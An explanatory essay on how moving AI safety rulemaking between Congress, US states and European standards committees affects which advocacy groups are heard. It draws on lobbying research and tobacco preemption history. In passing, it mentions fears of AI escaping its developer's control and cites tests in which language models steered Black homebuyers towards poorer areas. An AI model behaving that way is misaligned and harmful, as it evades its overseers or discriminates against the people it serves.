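# Who gets heard when AI safety rules are made in many places: venue shifting and advocacy capacity

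## The question and the terms it needs

Venue shifting is the movement of a policy question from one body with authority to decide it to another, such as from a national parliament to regional ones or from a legislature to a committee of engineers. Advocacy capacity is the money, staff, expertise, members and standing a group needs to take part in such a body and keep taking part. These bodies require very different things of participants, so a group that does well in one may lack the capacity to take part in another. The choice of where to make a rule can therefore also decide who has a say in it. Congress, the American states and European standards committees are all working on safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at the same time.

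One example of an AI safety rule is the duty of a company that builds a powerful AI system to work out what could go wrong with it and address the risks it finds. California's legislature included a version of this duty in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the largest frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The analysis lists more than fifty supporters, including groups worried about AI catastrophe, parents' groups, trade unions, privacy advocates and one AI developer, Anthropic. Nine business associations opposed the bill or wanted it changed.

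The European Union put a similar duty into its AI Act, which requires risk management for AI in sensitive uses such as education and the workplace. But legislators left the detail to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose committees write technical standards by consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who described themselves online as taking part in that committee. Companies and consultancies accounted for 55% of them, and civil society for 9%. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and people who mention their committee work on LinkedIn are not a random sample, but the European Commission conceded in reply that industry makes up the majority.

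Congress is a third possible author. Three bills now before it would hand the duty to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported. The people with a professional interest in those bills are numerous: Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring. (The authors cast a wide net, which takes in anyone whose filings mention self-driving vehicles or data centres.)

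These figures aren't comparable, because they count different things: letters of support, paid lobbyists and committee seats. The three duties differ too, since California's concerns catastrophes while the European one also covers discrimination. The contrast is still real, because a parents' group can get onto California's list by sending a letter but can't get onto the European committee that way.

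### Venues, and how issues move between them

A *venue* is a body with authority to decide an issue, such as a court or a congressional committee. The term comes from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, and *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) gives a textbook account of it. Each venue has its own language, participants and limits (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, 2006), and a campaign that fails in one may succeed in another.

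That gives the losing side a reason to go *venue shopping*, which means looking for, or trying to create, the venue where it is most likely to win. OpenAI's position on SB 53 looks like an example. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the company opposed the bill and argued for a national policy made in Washington. That position doesn't necessarily reveal its motive, though. Anthropic also told California that it would rather have a federal law, but it supported the state bill because it did not expect AI development to pause until Washington acted.

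*Venue shifting* is the broader term because an issue can move without anyone shopping for a new venue. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that was earlier and stricter than SB 53, and then convened an expert working group on frontier models. The issue moved from the legislature to an expert body, then returned as SB 53 after the group reported in June 2025.

Two kinds of shift need separate names. *Devolution* moves a decision from one central venue to many lower ones, as Congress would do if it told each state to write its own rules for chatbots. *Delegation* hands a decision to a private or expert body, as the EU did when it asked CEN and CENELEC to work out the details of risk management. Both take the decision away from the central legislature, but devolution gives an advocacy group more venues to cover, while delegation may leave only one, which is harder to get into.

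The *entry cost* is what a group must spend to be present where rules are made, before it spends anything on persuasion. To reach the European AI committee, for example, a group pays a membership fee to a national standards body and then asks for a place on the national delegation. A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch.

Advocacy capacity is the mix of resources a group uses to meet such demands, not a single quantity. *The question of interest group influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) lists campaign money, knowledge of what constituents want, technical expertise and information about other policymakers' opinions as resources that groups can exchange for influence. The value of each resource depends on whom the group is trying to influence. A parents' organisation with a hundred thousand members and no engineers has plenty to offer a state senator facing re-election,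 but very little to offer a working group drafting a test for biased data.

### Floors and ceilings

In many fields, several levels of government have authority over the same issue, which political scientists call *multilevel governance*. For instance, Congress, the state or the city may set an American worker's minimum wage. In the United States, the main tool for settling which rule prevails is preemption, by which a higher government limits what a lower one may do.

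ChangeLab Solutions' *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019) classifies preemption by what lower levels of government may still do. Under *floor preemption*, the higher government sets a minimum and lower ones may pass stricter laws. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and states may require more. *Ceiling preemption* forbids anything stricter. The federal law on cigarette warning labels, for example, bars states from adding their own warnings. Under *vacuum preemption*, the higher government makes no rule and forbids lower ones from making any. Alabama did this in 2016, when it barred its cities from setting a minimum wage and set none itself.

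The same law can look like a floor to a higher level of government and a ceiling to a lower one. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, a bar the legislature added while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' objections.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that floors and ceilings differ in kind. A ceiling places the whole decision in one institution at one moment. If that institution is badly informed, captured by the industry it regulates, or out of date five years later, nobody else has the power to correct it. A floor leaves other legislatures and courts able to act. Defenders of ceilings answer that they want to prevent this, because a manufacturer can plan around one settled rule but not around fifty changing ones.

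Neither device serves only one political side. ChangeLab Solutions, which mostly worries about states overriding cities on public health, points out that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 preempted discriminatory local policies. It also warns that if a statute sets a minimum and doesn't mention stricter local rules, a court may read the minimum as a ceiling. A floor lets an advocacy group seek stricter rules in another venue, though it must pay to work there, while a ceiling leaves it only the venue that wrote the rule.

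### Who the safety interests are

"The safety side" of AI policy is really several sets of groups that want AI's harms reduced and have different harms in mind.

The groups concerned with catastrophic risk worry about AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out cyberattacks or escapes its developer's control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations set out these groups' current demands in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026. They want mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, not companies. They also ask Congress for a "strong floor" that leaves states free to go further.

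Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media want stricter rules for the chatbots that children use. Common Sense Media also signed the September letter, which mentions child chatbot safety only briefly, near the end, among other measures that deserve attention. When a group joins a coalition, its own priority can get little space in the coalition's statements.

Consumer groups ask for enforceable rules for each sector and for regulators with the technical staff to apply them. Their concerns overlap heavily with those of civil-rights organisations, which focus on discrimination. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, covers hiring software, housing, surveillance and voting, and includes an essay defending state law as a way to hold technology companies to account. In September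 2026, consumer and civil-rights groups together opposed a clause in a digital-assets bill that would let financial firms obtain exemptions from existing law for AI experiments. Common Cause and others (2026) objected that the exemptions could extend to fair-housing and fair-lending law, and cited tests in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas of lower economic opportunity.

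Labour's concern is power in the workplace. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series produced with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, argues that workers need stronger bargaining rights as a counterweight when employers introduce AI.

These groups sometimes act together. Three labour bodies backed SB 53, alongside child-safety groups and organisations devoted to preventing human extinction. But no trade union signed the letter of 16 September 2026, and of the nine organisations that signed the 14 September letter about financial experiments, only Common Cause signed both. A venue that suits one of these interests may not help another.

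Companies also claim to speak for safety, so safety language is a poor guide to what each group wants. Anthropic told California's legislators that, without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work. It also said that the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, so its support was probably sincere but required little new of it. Opponents used safety arguments too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill, by considering developers' revenue, would miss small firms with dangerous models. Developers also disagree with each other. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were backing opposing bills in Illinois. The bill OpenAI backed would free frontier developers from liability for certain disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people.

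### Presence, voice and influence

Gaining access to rule-makers, being heard by them and getting the rules one wants are different achievements, and much of the writing on lobbying presents evidence of one as evidence of another.

*Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) helps define the first two terms, presence and voice. It distinguishes involvement, access and prominence. A group chooses its own involvement, within the limits of its resources, and with enough staff it can answer every public consultation. Access has to be granted by an official or politician, for example through an invitation to testify or a seat on an advisory committee. A group has prominence when policymakers take it for granted as the voice of some constituency, as when ministers say "the farm lobby" and mean the National Farmers Union. Involvement corresponds to presence,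 while access and prominence are both forms of voice.

Dür and De Bièvre define influence as control over outcomes, which goes further than access. They explain that many researchers have studied access instead because influence is very hard to measure. Groups exaggerate their opening demands, so a result well short of the demand may still be a win. A lobby may take credit for a result that public opinion produced. Two strong lobbies may cancel each other out and both look weak.

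The gap between access and influence can be wide. Dür and De Bièvre (2007), in *Inclusion without Influence?*, surveyed business groups and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that worked on European trade policy, and closely followed two disputes, one over trade agreements with developing countries and one over access to medicines. The NGOs had gained access to policymakers but had largely failed to change the outcome. Dür and De Bièvre argue that this was because the NGOs could neither threaten nor improve officials' chances of re-election or reappointment.

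SB 53 shows that counting supporters and opponents can give a badly misleading picture of who influenced a law. Supporters outnumbered registered opponents by more than five to one, and the bill passed. But before the final votes, the legislature removed the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue above which developers face the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's staff wrote that such changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. The changes may therefore be due to the nine business associations that opposed the bill, to the governor, who had vetoed the previous bill, or to both, and we can't tell which from the list of supporters and opponents.

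The same caution applies to Tanglis and O'Grady, who conclude that the surge of mostly corporate lobbyists has stifled federal regulation of AI. They may be right, but their figures measure only the lobbyists' presence, and Congress has other reasons for failing to pass legislation.

### Why tobacco, privacy and chemicals

AI rules are too new for anyone to know how most of the contests over them will end. Tobacco, privacy and chemicals regulation provide decades of finished contests, and these resemble the ones over AI in ways that ought to matter.

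In each case, the companies are large and fairly few, while the harm is spread over millions of people, whose interests are harder to organise. The parties dispute technical matters (what a cigarette delivers, what counts as tracking, what dose is safe), which gives an advantage to whoever has the expertise and makes it easier to tell everyone else that the subject is too specialised for them. Rules exist at several levels, so the parties can try to move a dispute from one level to another. Dür and De Bièvre mention that tobacco is also useful to researchers because it is not hard to establish what the industry wanted. Privacy is the closest case to AI, since many of the same companies now lobby on it.

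AI may still not fit the pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI have already taken opposite sides in two states, even though so few developers are large enough to come under SB 53's full requirements that they should find it easy to act as a bloc. A theory that treats industry as a single player can't account for a developer that asks for regulation and becomes a complicated ally for advocacy groups. The technology also changes so quickly that SB 53 requires a state agency to reconsider every year which models and developers the law should cover. The expertise that a small advocacy group acquires for one round of rulemaking may be out of date by the next.

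## What political science predicts

Political scientists disagree about whether having more venues helps the weaker side in a policy fight. Some think each extra venue gives people who lost elsewhere another chance. Others think a well-organised industry most easily gets its way in small, scattered venues. The two camps are partly describing different situations, because "more venues" can mean two things. A new venue may join an old one that keeps its authority, which gives the losers somewhere to appeal. Or a national decision may break up into fifty state decisions, which removes the venue with the largest audience.

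### Widening the conflict

The argument for more venues usually starts with the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on who joins it. In his account, newcomers always change the balance between the sides, so the losing side has a reason to draw in bystanders and the winning side has a reason to keep them out. Going to the government is one way to draw them in, because it makes a private quarrel public.

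In Schattschneider's account, institutions let some conflicts grow and stifle others. One of the surest ways to stop a conflict is to have no public body with the power to deal with it. Schattschneider also defended the separation of powers and two-chamber legislatures against the common charge that they are undemocratic. He argued that they slow decisions down, and that each delay gives people a chance to agitate, which may bring others into the conflict.

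Schattschneider thought local venues kept conflicts small. He listed localism, privacy and free enterprise among the ideas that have this effect, and he credited the nationalisation of politics with making conflicts larger. *The Semisovereign People* (1960) gives the example of a dispute that moves from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million, where it has 3,500 times as many potential participants. Devolving the dispute from the state to the village would reduce the number by the same factor.

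Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones turned the idea into an account of how powerful industries lose. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book published as *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, starts with how industries become powerful. While the public is excited about a new technology, an industry and sympathetic officials set up institutions that suit them both. The result is a *policy monopoly*, in which a few bodies handle the issue and its favourable image justifies leaving it to them.

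Nuclear power is their fullest example. In the 1950s Americans expected it to be almost free, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Then critics persuaded people to think of reactors as dangerous. That gave courts, state regulators and rival congressional committees a reason to claim part of the issue, and the resulting hearings and lawsuits produced more bad news about reactors. Changes in image and changes in venue each made the other easier, so the monopoly collapsed much faster than it would have if critics had worked only within the old committee.

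This theory is encouraging for anyone facing a rich industry, perhaps too encouraging. A book about how powerful industries can lose shows that challengers sometimes break a monopoly, but it's a poor guide to how often they do. Baumgartner and Jones also found states and cities generally more receptive to investment-type policies, and the federal government more inclined to consumption-type ones. A safety group that moves from Congress to the states may therefore meet legislators who care more about attracting employers, which is a separate issue from the number of legislatures.

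### Small venues and organised interests

James Madison made the classic argument for large venues in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787). A small society has few interests, so one is more likely to form a majority, and its members can more easily act together against everyone else. A large republic has so many interests that none will easily dominate.

Madison mainly feared majorities, such as debtors who wanted paper money, and thought voters could defeat a minority faction at the polls. His argument therefore fits poorly with the worries about corporate lobbying that it is often cited to support. By his standards, a state that passes a harsh AI law because most of its residents are frightened is as much an example of local faction as a state that passes no law because its largest employer objects.

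Grant McConnell's *Private Power and American Democracy* (1966) is about minorities that capture small units of government. Under a 1934 law, for instance, local boards of ranchers advised the federal government on who could graze animals on public land and how many they could graze. The ranchers cared a great deal about these decisions, and hardly anybody else in the district did. A national decision would have had to consider conservationists, taxpayers and people who wanted to use the land for something else. McConnell thought people often describe decentralisation as democracy when it hands public authority to whoever is strongest locally.

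Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that large groups struggle to organise because a policy win benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a rule would cost five companies $100 million in total and save ten million people $200 million. Each company would lose $20 million, so it will readily pay for a lobbyist. A member of the public would gain only $20 and would rather let somebody else pay. The public may therefore have no lobbyist, even though its total stake is twice as large. Some groups overcome this with foundation money, committed members or benefits that only members receive, but they start at a disadvantage.

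Extra venues probably worsen the public's disadvantage against companies in lobbying. A company that sells in all fifty states has a reason to pay for a lobbyist in each, but a parent in Ohio gets little from one in Arizona.

This does not prove that local governments are easier to capture in general. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), by the economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee, presents a formal model in which two parties compete for voters, some of whom know the parties' proposals and some of whom respond to campaign advertising. A wealthy lobby pays for the advertising in exchange for friendlier policies. If the local and national electorates are alike in every respect, the two levels are equally captured. Differences come from how well informed the voters are, how well organised the lobby is, and how close the elections are at each level. Local capture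 is worse, for example, if people follow national news and ignore their state legislature. Predicting which level is easier to capture therefore requires measuring these factors, and the answer may differ from one state to the next.

Later theory doesn't settle the question either. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025), a review of formal models, describes one model in which lobbying at several stages of a decision can reduce capture. In another, centralisation brings better-informed lobbying to the right decision-maker but can also increase the risk of capture.

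### Decisions few people watch

Venues also differ in how much public attention they get, and a national venue can get very little. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is about the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject of great interest to managers but almost none to voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had nothing to gain from learning the subject, so they deferred to people who already understood it, often in working groups that businesspeople dominated. Culpepper thought this advantage depends on voters not paying attention. Once an issue becomes prominent and stays that way, politicians can win votes by taking it up, and expertise counts for less.

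This makes delegation look riskier for safety groups than it would from the number of venues alone, because technical committees have small audiences almost by design.

A model that Groll and O'Halloran add to their review shows how an industry can win in such a place without visibly doing anything. Congress delegates a rule to an agency. On a scale of strictness, the industry wants 0, which means no regulation, and the agency wants *x*. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry spends effort *e* to pull it back towards 0, at a cost of α*e*². A small α means that lobbying is cheap for the industry. Each unit of effort also lowers the agency's payoff by β, because officials dislike having their proposals weakened.

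The agency can predict how hard the industry will pull and allows for it in what it proposes. Within the limits set by Congress, the final strictness comes out at *x* − β/2α, or at 0 if that figure is negative. Suppose the agency wants a strictness of 10 and β is 4. If α is 1, the rule comes out at 8. If α is 0.2, the rule comes out at 0: the agency proposes no regulation, and the industry never has to lobby against it. (The model has no safety group in it. One that could make a weak rule costly for the agency would pull the other way.)

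### How many venues a group can afford

Theories about extra venues assume that somebody can turn up in them. Three bodies of evidence bear on this, and they don't quite agree.

Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, are a useful case because both states and localities make decisions about them. Holyoke and colleagues (2012), in *Shopping in the political arena*, surveyed advocates on the issue in three states. Advocates preferred lawmakers who shared their views, as the theory of venue shopping predicts, but most were also drawn to any venue actively working on the issue. Advocates with fewer resources targeted fewer venues. Much of what looks like venue shopping may be groups going wherever a decision is about to be made.

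Federal lobbying disclosures show a similar constraint on a much larger scale. They contain about 1.1 million usable entries for 2008 to 2016, each covering one organisation's or firm's work for one client on one issue in one quarter. About 76% of the entries report lobbying Congress and 40% report lobbying the executive branch, but only 16% report both. An increase of two standard deviations in the (logged) number of lobbyists on an issue is associated with an increase of more than 30 percentage points in the chance of lobbying both branches. The causation could partly run the other way, since a group that has already decided to lobby both branches will assign more people.

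The disclosures also contain a result that fits poorly with Schattschneider's argument. When the public becomes more concerned about an issue, groups with very few lobbyists on it become less likely to lobby only Congress and more likely to lobby only the executive branch, while groups with the most lobbyists move towards Congress. Along with any larger audience, publicity seems to bring in the richest competitors. However, disclosures leave out letters from members and street protests, which are the tools a poor group would use on Congress once the public is paying attention.

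Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith (2015), in *Shopping or Specialization*, found by contrast that nonprofits involved in policymaking, most of which don't consider themselves advocacy groups, moved readily between legislatures and agencies but tended to stick to one level of government. The area they served and the source of their revenue predicted which venues they targeted, but their capacity did not. Every organisation in the study was already doing some advocacy, so capacity may still determine which groups advocate at all. But a group that a city pays to run shelters has reasons to lobby the city that have little to do with its lobbying budget. If most groups are like this, then moving an issue from Congress to the states mostly changes which groups work on it, because not all the national groups will follow.

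Groups also choose venues for reasons other than winning. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied how Canadian forest campaigners took their cause abroad, and found that venue shopping can be more experimental and less calculated than the theory implies. Campaigners chose venues partly to suit their organisation's needs and sense of identity, and changed venues when they came to understand the problem differently. This probably leads some groups into venues where their chances are worse. For example, a litigation group will tend to treat most problems as grounds for a lawsuit, and its donors may expect it to sue.

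### Whether money wins

All of this matters less if spending has little effect on policy, as the largest study of Washington lobbying suggests. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 federal issues, chosen by asking a weighted random sample of lobbyists what they had most recently worked on. They followed each issue for about four years. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the 64 issues where they could make the comparison. For each of eight kinds of resource, from campaign donations to friendly officials, the side with more won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

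They don't conclude that money is useless. One explanation is that rich and poor groups are often on the same side. Drug companies and AIDS activists lobbied together for public money to buy AIDS drugs, and each company paid $5,000 towards the campaign while each activist group paid $500. Both got the same result, so comparing the rich groups with the poor ones would show no difference. A well-funded push for change also alarms other well-funded groups, which then oppose it. Finally, policy stayed the same on about six issues in ten, and the existing policy may already have reflected what money bought years earlier. In that case, a rich group could get everything it wanted without any change.

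The overall average also hides the cases that most resemble AI safety. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources between those who wanted change and those who didn't. When the richer side was defending existing policy, it won six times out of seven. When the richer side wanted change, it got some change in five cases out of twelve. In a statistical model of all the issues, moving from a weak to a strong resource advantage (the 20th to the 80th percentile) raised defenders' chance of success after two years from 76% to 94%, and challengers' from 17% to 32%. Where no safety rule exists yet, an industry that opposes one is a rich defender of the status quo, the type that usually won. The number of such cases is small, but they are a better guide to AI safety than the typical issue, where the two sides were evenly matched.

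Other research gives money more weight. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page recorded the positions of thirty leading interest groups and ten big-lobbying industries on some 2,000 opinion-poll questions, and reached the opposite conclusion about organised influence, according to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). The choice of issues could explain much of the disagreement. Pollsters ask about matters they expect the public to have views on, while lobbyists spend much of their time on things like how Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. Neither project covers state capitals. Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014) reports that better data there have let researchers find more direct effects of money on the progress of bills. The reassuring finding about Washington may therefore not apply to the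 fifty venues that devolution would create.

### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how entry costs and budgets interact. Industry has $30 million and safety groups have $3 million. Each side pays $0.25 million for each venue it enters and spends the rest of its budget on persuasion. A side's chance of winning in a venue equals its share of the persuasion spending there.

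In one national venue, safety groups have $2.75 million left for persuasion and industry has $29.75 million. Safety groups therefore win 8.5% of the time (2.75/32.5).

If fifty states make the decision instead, safety groups enter six, which costs $1.5 million and leaves $0.25 million for persuasion in each. The outcome then depends on whether industry enters all fifty states and spreads its money evenly, or waits to see where safety groups go and enters only those six.

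| | Safety groups' persuasion money per venue | Industry's persuasion money per venue | Safety groups' chance in each venue they enter | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national venue | $2.75m | $29.75m | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Fifty states, industry in all of them | $0.25m | $0.35m | 42% | 96% |
| Fifty states, industry in the same six | $0.25m | $4.75m | 5% | 26% |

The last column assumes that the six contests are independent, but their results would be linked because the same experts testify and the same advertisements run everywhere. If the six states all went the same way, the 96% would drop to 42% and the 26% to 5%.

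Even with a 96% chance of winning at least one state, safety groups would win only about 2.5 on average and be absent from 44. If all the states had equal populations, the new laws would cover an average of 5% of the country, which is worse than an 8.5% chance of covering all of it. Safety groups would do better to pick the six most populous states, where about two-fifths of Americans live. Average coverage would then be about 17% if industry spread its effort across all the states, and 2% if it concentrated on the same six.

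Two of the example's assumptions favor safety groups. The first is that industry pays the full entry cost in every state, although large companies often have lobbyists in state capitals already. Without that cost, industry could spend $0.6 million on persuasion in each of the fifty states, and safety groups' chance of winning in each of their six would fall from 42% to 29%. The second is that the status quo has no advantage. But the example also assumes that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, which puts the poorer side at a much greater disadvantage than most of the Washington evidence would justify.

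### What the result depends on

In the example, the outcome depends most on whether industry can concentrate its money. Bills are public, so a trade association can wait to see which ones are advancing and send its lobbyists there. This is harder when many bills advance at once, because a lobbyist who knows the Texas legislature is of little use in New York's. Safety groups therefore gain from acting in many states at once, but their budgets make this difficult unless local groups with their own money join in.

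A victory in one state may also change what companies do in others. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) called this the *California effect*, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. California was too large a market to abandon, and carmakers had reasons to avoid designing different cars for different states. Other states also adopted California's standards. The effect is strongest when a company can't cheaply treat one state's customers differently. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in California has tested it for everyone, but it can limit an age check to Californian users.

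If one state's rule is enough, safety groups should spend all their money there. In the example, they would win 89% of the time against an industry that had spread its budget over fifty states. But industry would also know the stakes and spend its whole budget in that state, which would cut the groups' chance back to 8.5%. A state that effectively decides for the whole country is likely to see a fight as big as a national one. Laws can also spread without help from companies, when one government copies another or reacts to what its own cities have done. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested this with smoking bans.

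The other danger is that a higher level of government will cancel the win. *National Conflict in a Federal System* (Gordon and Landa, 2020) models two levels of government, with states that want different things and are affected by each other's policies. In the model, national policy can be more polarising in a federal system than in a unitary one, even when people's demand for policy is the same, so state laws don't necessarily calm the national argument. Industry could let safety groups win their six states and spend its $30 million on a federal law that forbids all such rules. Safety groups that had put everything into the states would have nothing left to oppose it.

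Safety groups would still have one advantage once the state laws exist, because they would be defending existing policy and industry would be asking for change. In the study of 98 federal issues, poorer defenders held off much richer challengers in seven cases out of twelve. The president's position could easily matter more than the money. The same study put defenders' chance of keeping a policy for two years at 88% when the administration was not pushing to change it, and at 29% when it was.

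## Local smoking bans and state preemption

In the 1980s and 1990s, American tobacco companies kept losing to health campaigners in city councils, so they went to state legislatures for laws that cancelled the cities' rules and forbade new ones. Most of the research on this comes from people who wanted less smoking, but it draws heavily on the companies' internal documents, which lawsuits made public. The industry's reasons for changing venue are therefore unusually clear.

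### From city councils to state capitals

The first modern smoking laws came from both states and cities. Minnesota restricted smoking in workplaces, restaurants and public places in 1975, and Berkeley, California, passed the first modern city ordinance in 1977. By the early 1980s most of the progress was local, according to *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control* (Hobart, Shopland and colleagues, 2000), part of a National Cancer Institute monograph. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in nonsmokers, and by 1988 local governments had passed nearly 400 ordinances. The early ones mostly confined smoking to certain areas. In the 1990s many cities banned it from restaurants or workplaces altogether, and more than 110 had passed smoke-free rules before Vermont became the first state to do so, in 1993.

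Smoking bans threatened tobacco companies' sales. In 1992 Philip Morris estimated that a ban in every workplace would cut average cigarette consumption by 9 to 10% and raise the quit rate by 74%. In 1986 a tobacco executive had already told a trade journal that the industry had a reasonably good record against state restrictions but a less encouraging one against local measures, and that it could lose the whole battle "in bits and pieces".

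One response was to offer cities a substitute for legislation. Philip Morris introduced its Accommodation Program in Pittsburgh in 1987 to block an ordinance on smoking in restaurants. Businesses in such programmes set aside smoking areas and put up signs. The industry and its allies later promoted similar schemes elsewhere, including in Montrose, Colorado, and Niagara County, New York. A 1994 company memo on California proposed "smoking accommodation" ordinances as a way to "confound the antis".

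The tobacco industry still had to fight one city at a time, which state preemption made unnecessary. In 1985 the industry backed a Florida law that voided a handful of local smoking ordinances and barred new ones. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, made such laws its goal for the 1990 legislative session. Seven states had laws barring stricter local rules on indoor smoking in 1990, and 17 had them by the end of 1999. For local rules on young people's access to tobacco, the number of preempting states rose from one to 22.

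To win preemption, the industry had to get a bill passed, which is usually harder than blocking one. It helped that most of these provisions were part of a statewide smoking law, typically a weak one with many exemptions, so a legislator could vote for preemption and claim to have voted for public health. In a 1991 memo, the Smokeless Tobacco Council described a plan to have friendly legislators introduce a bill that looked as much as possible like what the health groups wanted, while the companies pretended to oppose it. Health groups had to choose between a weak statewide rule and the freedom to seek strong local ones, and the choice often divided them.

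The industry's public case for preemption was about fairness. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) describes its main arguments: businesses in neighbouring towns should face the same rules, owners should set their own smoking policies, and local bans would hurt bars and restaurants. The first argument has some merit, since a restaurant near a town line might lose smokers to the next town. But a strict statewide law would also solve that problem, and the industry wanted lenient ones. Its evidence on lost business was poor. Industry front groups asked restaurant owners in Beverly Hills how much trade a smoking ban had cost them and publicised their answer of 30%. Researchers who checked the sales figures found that sales had risen by 2.4%.

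### Why the industry did better in state legislatures

The Tobacco Institute budgeted for lobbyists in every state, and many of them also worked for insurers, banks, restaurants or convenience stores. A lobbyist with several powerful clients can trade support on one bill for support on another. The companies gave money to legislative leaders and committee chairs in particular, including some who weren't especially friendly. A chair can kill a bill by never scheduling a hearing, and then nobody has to vote for tobacco in public. (Legislators who received more tobacco money did vote more often with the industry, but companies also give to people who already agree with them, so the contributions may not have changed many votes.)

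City councils offered much less of this. There were too many local campaigns, too widely scattered, for the industry to cover them all, and council members were more directly accountable to the people who turned up. A 1982 study for the Tobacco Institute found that open industry opposition increased support for nonsmokers' rights legislation, so the companies worked through hired public affairs firms and groups with neutral names, such as Restaurants for a Sound Voluntary Policy. The National Smokers Alliance, which Philip Morris launched in 1993 with more than $7 million, presented itself as a grassroots organisation. In 1996 it took in over $9 million, of which less than $74,000 came from membership dues.

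All this is compatible with McConnell's argument about local capture, because here the powerful interest wasn't local. McConnell's ranchers lived in the districts whose grazing they controlled, but hardly anyone in Berkeley made cigarettes. The nearest local equivalent of the ranchers was the restaurant trade, so the tobacco companies tried hard to recruit it.

The industry's advantage at the state level also depended on whether legislators or voters were deciding. In 1994 tobacco companies spent at least $18.9 million on Proposition 188, a California ballot measure that would have repealed every local tobacco ordinance in the state, and voters soundly rejected it. The industry's strength elsewhere lay in dealing with legislators out of public view. The size of the jurisdiction can't explain it, because California's electorate was far larger than any city's.

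State laws were not always weak. In 1995 an occupational safety board in Maryland proposed to end smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, including bars. The industry supported a lawsuit that delayed the rule, and the legislature replaced it with a law that exempted bars and the bar areas of restaurants. Even so, the share of Maryland's indoor workers in smoke-free workplaces rose from 53% in 1993 to just over 84% in 1996, one of the highest rates in the country. Some health advocates preferred state laws because one compromise could protect more people than years of town-by-town campaigning.

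### What preemption changed

Mowery and colleagues studied the effect of preemption nationally by comparing the 18 states that preempted local smoking restrictions at the end of 2001 with the other 32 and the District of Columbia. They scored each preemptive law by how many kinds of places it covered and how long it had been in effect. They used a large Census Bureau survey to see whether people in states with higher scores were less likely to have smoke-free workplaces or to support bans, adjusting for state smoking laws, tobacco taxes, anti-smoking budgets, region and personal characteristics.

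Preempting states had a mean of 34.8 local ordinances, compared with 80.8 in other states. The difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied so much within each group. California had 706 ordinances and Massachusetts had 471. Without those two, the mean for states that did not preempt drops to about 48. Workers in preempting states were less likely to have smoke-free workplaces, but this result also fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). The clearest finding was that current smokers in preempting states were significantly less likely to support smoking bans than those in other states. Former smokers and people who had never smoked were also less likely to support bans in preempting states, but not significantly.

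Mowery and colleagues suggest that local campaigns change people's minds through hearings, press coverage and then the experience of a ban, and that preemption prevents this. That's plausible, but a comparison at one date can't show whether preemption or smokers' attitudes came first. States whose smokers already opposed bans may have been more likely to pass preemption.

Following the same states over time avoids part of the problem. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) tracked states from 1999 to 2021 and found that preemption was associated with significantly fewer localities acting on workplace smoking. In Illinois, two localities passed workplace laws while the state preempted them, and 27 did so after repeal. In Louisiana, the numbers were zero and 21. Nevada and Rhode Island had no local smoke-free laws before or after repeal. These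 figures overstate the effect because the periods after repeal were longer and states that repeal preemption are probably turning against smoking anyway.

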